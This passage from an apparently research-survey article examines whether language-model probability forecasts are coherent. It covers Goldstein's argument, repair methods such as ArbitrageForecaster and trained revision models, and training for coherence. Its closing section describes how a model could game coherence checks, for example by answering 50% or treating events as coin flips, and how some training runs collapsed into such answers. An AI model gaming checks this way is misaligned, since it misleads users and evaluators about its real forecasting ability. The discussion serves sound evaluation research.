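Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2025) made a similar comparison for medical predictions in *AutoElicit*. They used linear models, which predict an outcome by multiplying each patient characteristic by a weight and adding up the results. Before seeing data, a statistician can express an opinion about each weight as a probability distribution, called a prior. The researchers asked GPT-3.5-turbo for the mean and standard deviation of each weight's prior, using 100 differently worded descriptions of the task.

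The researchers then tried to infer the priors the language model used in its own predictions. They invented 25 sets of patient characteristics at a time, told the language model to predict the outcomes as a linear model would, and found the linear weights that best fitted its predictions. Repeating this many times gave a distribution for each weight. They compared the stated and inferred distributions with a statistic that is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1.

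| Task | Difference between stated and inferred priors |
|---|---|
| Urinary tract infection | 0.39 |
| Diabetes | 0.38 |
| Breast cancer | 0.31 |
| Heart disease | 0.18 |
| Hypothyroidism | 0.15 |

Capstick and colleagues offer two explanations. The stated priors may misrepresent the information the model has learned, or the model may fail to use that information when it predicts. They favour the second because the inferred weights were often centred near zero, as they would be if the model had little information about which characteristics mattered. The stated priors also contained useful information, since they improved predictions about urinary tract infections in a private dataset that could not have been in the model's training data.

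Some of the difference may come from the comparison itself. The spread of a stated prior represents uncertainty about a weight, while the spread of the inferred weights also reflects how much the predictions varied between runs, so the two could differ even if the model had one consistent opinion. GPT-3.5-turbo also had to act as a linear model without writing out its calculations, so the result is weak evidence about current reasoning models.

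### Goldstein's argument that next-word predictors must be incoherent

The philosopher Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that even a perfect next-word predictor would give incoherent probabilities. The argument has four premises:

1. The model produces an answer either by choosing the most probable text or by sampling from its token probabilities.
2. The token probabilities respect meaning. For example, the probability of answering "yes" to a question equals the probability of answering "no" to its opposite.
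3. The model is uncertain which statement about likelihood comes next, and spreads its probability over several.
4. A user asks the questions in separate prompts.

Suppose A and B can't both happen, like two teams winning the same cup. The model considers three hypotheses about their chances.

| Hypothesis | Weight | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
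| 2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

Each hypothesis is coherent. When asked about A, the model gives "30%" a probability of 0.4 and the other two answers 0.3 each, so its most probable answer is 30%. For B, it is 40%. But hypotheses 2 and 3 agree on "A or B", so "30%" has a probability of 0.6 and is the most probable answer. The three answers are therefore 30%, 40% and 30%, although the last should be 70%, the sum of the first two. If the model used these figures as prices for bets that pay $100, a bettor could make a guaranteed $40 from it.

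A person with the same uncertainty would average the hypotheses instead of choosing among them. Goldstein notes that this gives 0.4 × 30% + 0.3 × 10% + 0.3 × 20% = 21% for A, 25% for B and 46% for "A or B", which is coherent. Choosing causes the problem because the most probable statement about a likelihood is not the same as the likelihood.

Goldstein considers three ways a model might avoid incoherence. First, when its earlier answers are in the context, the model can make the next one fit them, so a single conversation may be coherent even though the model as a whole is not. This agrees with the results of joint queries. Second, the model might contain coherent probabilities that it doesn't state, but Goldstein argues that these would not count as beliefs unless they guided its actions in the right way. Third, the model could lose one of its ideal features, either because its token probabilities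 conflict with meaning or because it becomes certain of one answer. Goldstein thinks training discourages both, because they would make the model worse at predicting text.

The argument is valid for cases like the one in the table, but it doesn't show how common or how large the errors are. It also requires the less likely hypotheses to assign the same probability to "A or B" but different probabilities to A and B separately. When a model samples its answers, the errors can occur without this coincidence, but they become a form of noise. The averages of many sampled answers would approach 21%, 25% and 46%, which are coherent.

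This lets us test the premises together. Averaging did not make the answers coherent in either the stock or the census test, where the rules involve only sums, so much of the incoherence must have come from something other than sampling from probabilities that respect meaning. These models fall short of the ideal that Goldstein grants them, and they are incoherent partly for more ordinary reasons, such as miscounting or missing facts.

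Even averaged answers can conflict when the rule relating them involves a product. Suppose a model has two equally likely hypotheses about a ferry. Under one, the chance of a storm and the chance of cancellation in a storm are both 0.8. Under the other, both are 0.2. The chance of a storm and a cancellation together is 0.64 or 0.04, which averages 0.34, but multiplying the averages of the separate answers gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Some of the persistent incoherence in Potash's tests could have arisen this way.

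### Do the premises hold for models that reason first?

A model that reasons before answering can avoid the problem in the table by writing out the hypotheses and averaging them. Almost any author would write "0.21" after "0.12 + 0.03 + 0.06 =", so a good next-word predictor should give it a probability near 1. Predicting text well requires such extreme probabilities wherever the preceding text determines what comes next, contrary to Goldstein's argument that training penalises them. The third premise can therefore be false for the final answer, even though the system still works by predicting words.

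The uncertainty may then move into the reasoning. A model might generate different hypotheses in separate sessions, or weight them differently, and its final answers could still conflict. Whether they do depends on how much the question determines the reasoning.

Potash's results fit this account. On problems that stated every probability, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 had persistent incoherence of only 0.01 and 0.03 in log-odds, with noise of 0.12 and 0.07. On problems that required judgement, the noise rose to 0.18 and 0.43, and GPT-6.1 Sol's persistent incoherence rose to 0.11. Opus's estimated persistent incoherence was zero, though the data are consistent with values up to 0.17.

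Next-word prediction thus does not make incoherence unavoidable in models that reason. Goldstein's argument applies more directly to systems that must answer immediately with a single number, as many of the models in the older studies did. The risk it describes remains for reasoning models, and is greatest when the evidence is vague and the model must interpret it anew in each session.

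## Repairing incoherent answers, and the effect on accuracy

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.5 and its opposite 0.7. The two should add up to 1, and the nearest pair that does is 0.4 and 0.6. Moving to that pair lowers the total squared error by 0.02 whether or not the event happens.

| | Total squared error of 0.5 and 0.7 | Total squared error of 0.4 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
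| The event happens | 0.25 + 0.49 = 0.74 | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |
| The event doesn't happen | 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34 | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 |

The Brier score, which is the average of the two squared errors, therefore falls by 0.01 in either case.

Geometry explains why the gain is certain. If we plot the two probabilities as a point, the coherent pairs form a line whose ends are the two possible outcomes, (1, 0) and (0, 1). The total squared error is the squared distance from the forecast to the outcome. The shortest path from (0.5, 0.7) to the line meets it at a right angle at (0.4, 0.6), so by Pythagoras' theorem, moving the forecast there reduces its squared distance to either end by 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. With more events, the coherent forecasts fill a solid shape and the angle may be wider than a right angle, so the gain is at least the squared distance moved.

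Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved that for a broad class of scoring rules, any incoherent forecast can be replaced by a coherent one that has a better total score in every possible case. No such replacement exists for a coherent forecast. The scoring rule must be continuous and "proper", which means that forecasters expect their best score when they state what they believe. Squared error is proper, but absolute error is not. In the example, the repair leaves the total absolute error unchanged, at 1.2 if the event happens and 0.8 if it doesn't. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) examines which conditions the theorem needs.

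Moving to the wrong coherent forecast can increase the error. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 are coherent too, but moving to them would raise the total squared error from 0.34 to 1.62 if the event doesn't happen. A repair doesn't have to enforce every rule, since Dragonevskiy proved that moving to the nearest forecast that satisfies only some of the linear rules also reduces the total squared error in every case.

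### Why a single answer can get worse

The guarantee applies to the total error, so a repair can still make an individual answer worse. If the event in the example happens, the squared error of the first answer rises from 0.25 to 0.36, and someone who asked only that question would have had a more accurate answer without the repair.

A repair based only on the numbers can't account for which answer deserves more trust. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who gives a candidate a 0.40 chance of winning by at least 1% and a 0.50 chance of winning by at least 5%. The nearest coherent forecast is 0.45 for both. If the true probabilities are 0.40 and 0.30, the repair makes the correct first answer wrong, although it reduces the total squared distance from the truth from 0.04 to 0.025.

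The same reasoning applies to means. *Nonlinear reconciliation* (2025) cites a theorem by Panagiotelis and colleagues showing that overall error falls when forecasts of totals and parts are moved to the nearest set that adds up. A single figure can still get worse, as happened to one Chicago tract in the census study. The guarantee can fail when the rule is not linear, as when a rate must equal one count divided by another. The values that satisfy the rule then lie on a curved surface, so the angle in the proof can be less than a right angle. In the least favourable simulations in *Forecast reconciliation with non-linear constraints* (2025), the adjustment still helped in roughly 80% to 90% of cases.

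### ArbitrageForecaster

Paleka and colleagues built a repair method, ArbitrageForecaster, from their market-maker measure. To answer a question, it takes the following steps:

1. It writes linked questions for one of the rules, such as a question about the opposite event.
2. It puts each question separately to an ordinary forecaster, here GPT-4o mini.
3. It calculates the prices to which a trader would move these answers to guarantee the largest profit.
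4. It returns the new price for the original question.

For answers of 0.5 and 0.7, the new prices are about 0.396 and 0.604, rather than 0.4 and 0.6, because the market maker uses logarithms instead of squared errors. The trader's profit, about 0.043, is the guaranteed improvement in the logarithmic score.

ArbitrageForecaster can still give inconsistent answers, because it uses a different set of linked questions for each question it answers. Suppose GPT-4o mini answers 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a rewording of it, and 0.7 to a rewording of the rewording. Given the original question, ArbitrageForecaster combines 0.5 and 0.6 and answers about 0.55. Given the first rewording, it combines 0.6 and 0.7 and answers about 0.65, so the two answers are still 0.1 apart.

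Applying the method repeatedly to its own answers can make them coherent. For rules where the linked question is always the same, Paleka and colleagues proved that the violation disappears if the repeated answers settle at values strictly between 0 and 1. But each layer multiplies the number of model calls. With all ten rules, one layer takes 49 calls per question, and four layers would take 49⁴, or almost six million, which would cost about $2,500 per question.

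They therefore tested only a few versions. The table shows the average market-maker profit on news questions after four layers of the negation rule, the paraphrase rule or both, and after applying the total probability rule four times in a row with new linked questions. Lower profit is better.

| Check | GPT-4o mini | Negation | Paraphrase | Both | Total probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.036 | 0.004 | 0.024 | 0.003 | 0.025 |
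| Paraphrase | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Total probability | 0.015 | 0.007 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.007 |
| And | 0.006 | 0.035 | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.001 |
| But | 0.053 | 0.107 | 0.048 | 0.083 | 0.035 |
| Conditional | 0.062 | 0.131 | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.040 |
| Double conditional | 0.084 | 0.136 | 0.079 | 0.115 | 0.044 |
| All ten checks | 0.030 | 0.046 | 0.026 | 0.031 | 0.017 |
| Brier score | 0.185 | 0.201 | 0.175 | 0.202 | 0.173 |

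Every version became more consistent on the checks it used. The negation version cut violations on the negation check to a ninth, but it roughly doubled violations on the "but" and conditional checks, and its forecasts became less accurate. Paleka and colleagues concluded that the method does not reliably improve accuracy or performance on other checks.

The loss of accuracy doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem covers the total score for an event and its opposite, while the benchmark scores only the original question. If GPT-4o mini was less accurate about the opposite events, using those answers in the repair would have made the answers to the original questions less accurate.

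The total probability version did better, with lower average violations on all ten checks. It also had the best Brier score in the table, 0.172, but it reached that score after one round, and three more rounds did not improve it. Part of the gain may come from averaging several noisy answers. Paleka and colleagues suggest comparing this version with a model that considers the related questions in its own reasoning before it answers.

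### Using the reasoning behind each forecast

Yuan and colleagues developed a method that also examines why the forecaster gave each answer. For every question, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a cluster of linked questions about the opposite event, the alternatives that completed a list of mutually exclusive outcomes, and a chain of events in which each implies the next. Clusters averaged about seven questions, including the original. Another model checked the logic, and the researchers found no errors in the 150 approved groups they reviewed by hand.

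The GPT-5.1 system with web search described earlier produced the original forecasts, giving a probability and reasoning for each question. Yuan and colleagues then trained a smaller open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to revise the forecasts. For each question, this model reads all the forecasts and reasoning in the cluster and predicts "yes" or "no". The revised forecast is the probability of the "yes" token divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

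The training gave about equal weight to three goals: a low Brier score on the original questions, few violations of the rules, and forecasts close to those of GPT-5.1. The outcomes of most linked questions were unknown, so only the last two goals applied to them.

The test used 1,587 questions, all released after the Qwen model. The table gives averages over three training runs.

| Measure | GPT-5.1 with search | After revision | Change |
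|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.1517 | 0.1375 | −9.3% |
| Squared miss for an event and its opposite | 0.0468 | 0.0052 | −88.9% |
| Squared miss for lists of exclusive outcomes | 0.2237 | 0.0220 | −90.2% |
| Average amount by which neighbours in a chain are in the wrong order | 0.0186 | 0.0032 | −82.5% |

All four improvements were statistically clear, but squaring makes two of them look larger. The root-mean-square miss fell by about two thirds, from 0.22 to 0.07 for opposites and from 0.47 to 0.15 for lists. With a miss of 0.15, the probabilities in a list could still add up to 1.15, which is noticeably incoherent.

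The forecaster had been less accurate about the opposite events, with a Brier score of 0.176 compared with 0.152 for the originals. A coherent forecaster would have the same score on both. After the revision, the scores were 0.141 and 0.138.

Yuan and colleagues compared their method with simpler alternatives and with versions of it that left out one part. In this comparison, violations of the rules for opposites and lists are combined.

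| Method | Brier score | Opposites and lists | Chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86.1% | −82.5% |
| Average of ten GPT-5.1 forecasts | −6.6% | −41.5% | −53.5% |
| Projection (moving to the nearest coherent forecasts) | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1, told the rules and asked to revise the numbers | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |
| Full method without the reasoning | −2.7% | −81.7% | −79.4% |
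| Full method without the goal of few violations | −9.7% | −51.7% | −37.4% |
| Full method with ten forecasts of one question instead of linked questions | −8.9% | −57.8% | −49.8% |
| Untrained GPT-5.1, given the forecasts and reasoning | −5.8% | −18.3% | −2.2% |

Projection made the forecasts perfectly coherent but improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. Without the reasoning, the full method improved the score by almost the same amount as projection, so the reasoning accounts for most of the full method's improvement in accuracy.

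Coherence seems to have contributed little to accuracy. The model was just as accurate without the goal of few violations, and nearly as accurate when it read ten forecasts of the same question instead of linked ones. Neither difference was statistically clear, nor was the full method's lead over the average of ten forecasts. Yuan and colleagues did show that their method improves both accuracy and coherence, and none of the alternatives improved both as much. But a user who cares only about accuracy could get most of the benefit by averaging repeated forecasts.

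The method also requires someone to supply the links between questions, and it handles only three kinds of rule. It doesn't cover the rules for conditional probabilities, which were the most closely associated with accuracy in the earlier comparison of forecasters.

### Training for coherence

Repairing answers afterwards takes extra queries for every question, so some researchers want to train models to give coherent answers in the first place. In August 2026, Andrews proposed penalizing incoherent answers during training. In September, Dragonevskiy trained small models against an opponent that bets on their contradictions. In October, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues examined models trained to imitate an ideal Bayesian (*Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*). The evidence for these approaches differs greatly.

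| Work | Proved | Tested | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrews | Properties of two penalties for inconsistent choices | Nothing | Training with the penalties |
| Dragonevskiy | Enforcing some of the rules improves the total squared error in every case | Training on simple statements, with models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters | Training on free text, and answers given as ranges |
| Tsvilodub and colleagues | Nothing | One recommendation task, with models of 7 to 9 billion parameters | Other tasks with a known Bayesian solution |

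Andrews starts from representation theorems, which show that behaviour meets certain conditions exactly when some consistent objective could explain it. De Finetti's result about Dutch books is one example. A developer could therefore use the arbitrage profit on a constructed set of events as a training penalty, without knowing the events' outcomes or collecting human feedback.

Another of these theorems, by Afriat, covers choices. Suppose a shopper has $9 to spend. When tea costs $1 and coffee $2, the shopper buys one tea and four coffees. When the prices are swapped, the shopper buys four teas and one coffee. Each time, the other basket would have cost only $6, so the shopper seems to prefer each basket to the other. The contradiction disappears only if we ignore alternatives that cost more than two thirds of the budget, so the penalty is one third. Andrews proved that if prices are drawn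 at random and the shopper spends the whole budget, then with probability one this penalty is zero exactly when the choices are consistent. A third theorem, by Echenique and Saito, covers bets, where one set of beliefs and one set of preferences must together explain all the choices.

Dragonevskiy's opponent may bet on only a few statements at a time, which keeps the calculation manageable. In the main experiments, it could bet on a statement and its opposite, or on the same statement in two question formats. The model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, was trained to answer factual questions, with a penalty equal to the opponent's guaranteed profit. On new statements and their opposites, the median profit was 0.003, compared with 0.331 for a model trained on the facts alone.

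However, two of the four runs collapsed. In one, the model gave every statement a probability of 0.5. In the other, it gave extreme probabilities that were consistent with each other but had little to do with whether the statements were true.

Dragonevskiy then added a Brier-score term for statements whose truth was known and repeated the experiment with ten runs. The median profit on opposites was 0.0015, compared with 0.282 without the penalty and the new term. The average profit from betting across formats fell from 0.116 to 0.041, and the model's accuracy on facts rose slightly, from 83.2% to 84.8%. Eight of the ten runs met the stability standard Dragonevskiy had set beforehand.

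The Brier-score term alone reduced the profit on opposites to 0.118 but did not reduce the contradictions between formats, which required the betting penalty. The approach also worked on Phi-3.5-mini, a model from another family. At 7 billion parameters, one of four runs collapsed with the original settings, but none of four did after Dragonevskiy adjusted the settings.

Projecting the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers raised accuracy from 52.7% to 61.2% on pairs of opposites, but lowered it from 50.0% to 46.8% on statements in two formats. Accuracy can fall because the theorem guarantees only a lower squared error, which doesn't ensure that more answers will be on the right side of 50%.

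Tsvilodub and colleagues studied models that Qiu and colleagues had trained to recommend flights. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user preferred. One version of Gemma 2 9B was trained on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, and another on the user's actual choices. The first version agreed with the ideal assistant 84% of the time, and the second 69%. This measure favours the first version because it was trained on that assistant's recommendations, but the two versions also differed internally.

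The researchers used probes to read each model's beliefs about the user from its internal activity, then calculated the best recommendation from those beliefs. For the Bayesian-trained model, the calculated recommendations agreed with the ideal assistant's 86% of the time, only slightly more than the 84% for the model's own recommendations. For the other model, agreement rose from 69% to 78%. The Bayesian-trained model was therefore already using its beliefs well, and its remaining errors came mainly from errors in the beliefs. When the researchers altered those beliefs, its recommendations usually changed as they should, but not always. They concluded that the model was not a genuine Bayesian decision maker.

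This study didn't test whether the models' stated probabilities were jointly coherent. The training method also requires a task where someone can calculate the ideal answer, which isn't possible for most questions about future events.

### Passing the checks without knowing more

A model can learn to satisfy coherence checks without learning anything about the world. The simplest way is to answer 50% to every yes-or-no question. As shown earlier, this passes seven of Paleka and colleagues' ten checks, although its Brier score is a poor 0.25. Dragonevskiy's collapsed runs show that training can produce this behaviour.

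Paleka and colleagues suggest choosing several checks at random for each question, so that a model can't specialise in a few. If three different checks were drawn from the ten, a model that always answers 50% would pass all three 29% of the time. If five were drawn, it would pass all five 8% of the time. Over many questions, it would almost certainly fail some checks.

They expect that a model without a consistent world model would struggle to pass a wide variety of checks, but it could pass all ten by treating every basic event as an independent coin flip. It would answer 50% for A and for B, 25% for "A and B", 75% for "A or B", and 50% for B if A happens. It must recognise how the questions are related, but it doesn't need to know anything about the events. Tests that use a complete set of events have the same weakness. In the stock-return test, answering 50% to everything fails because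 the four ranges add up to 200%, but a model that gives each range 25% and adds correctly would pass.

Another proposal is to have a second model search for questions that expose contradictions. Dragonevskiy tried a simple version, in which a small network could bet on four genuine logical relations or four false ones without being told which were which. It learned to put 75% of its stakes on the genuine relations, up from about 50% at the start. Using a second model this way makes contradictions harder to hide, but it can't flag the coin-flip model, because that model's answers don't contradict each other.

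Yuan and colleagues and Dragonevskiy both rewarded accuracy along with coherence, which addresses the problem more directly. The coin-flip model would do badly on their Brier-score terms, but these terms work only where the answers are known. A model could learn to forecast well on questions that resolve soon and still give coherent but uninformative answers to questions about 2050, where coherence tests are most needed. Yuan and colleagues' penalty for moving away from the original forecasts offers some protection because it can be calculated without known outcomes, but it also preserves some of the original errors.

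It may be safest to train for accuracy and use coherence only as a test. Training that never rewards coherence, like that of Chandak and colleagues' forecasting model, doesn't reinforce gaming the coherence checks.
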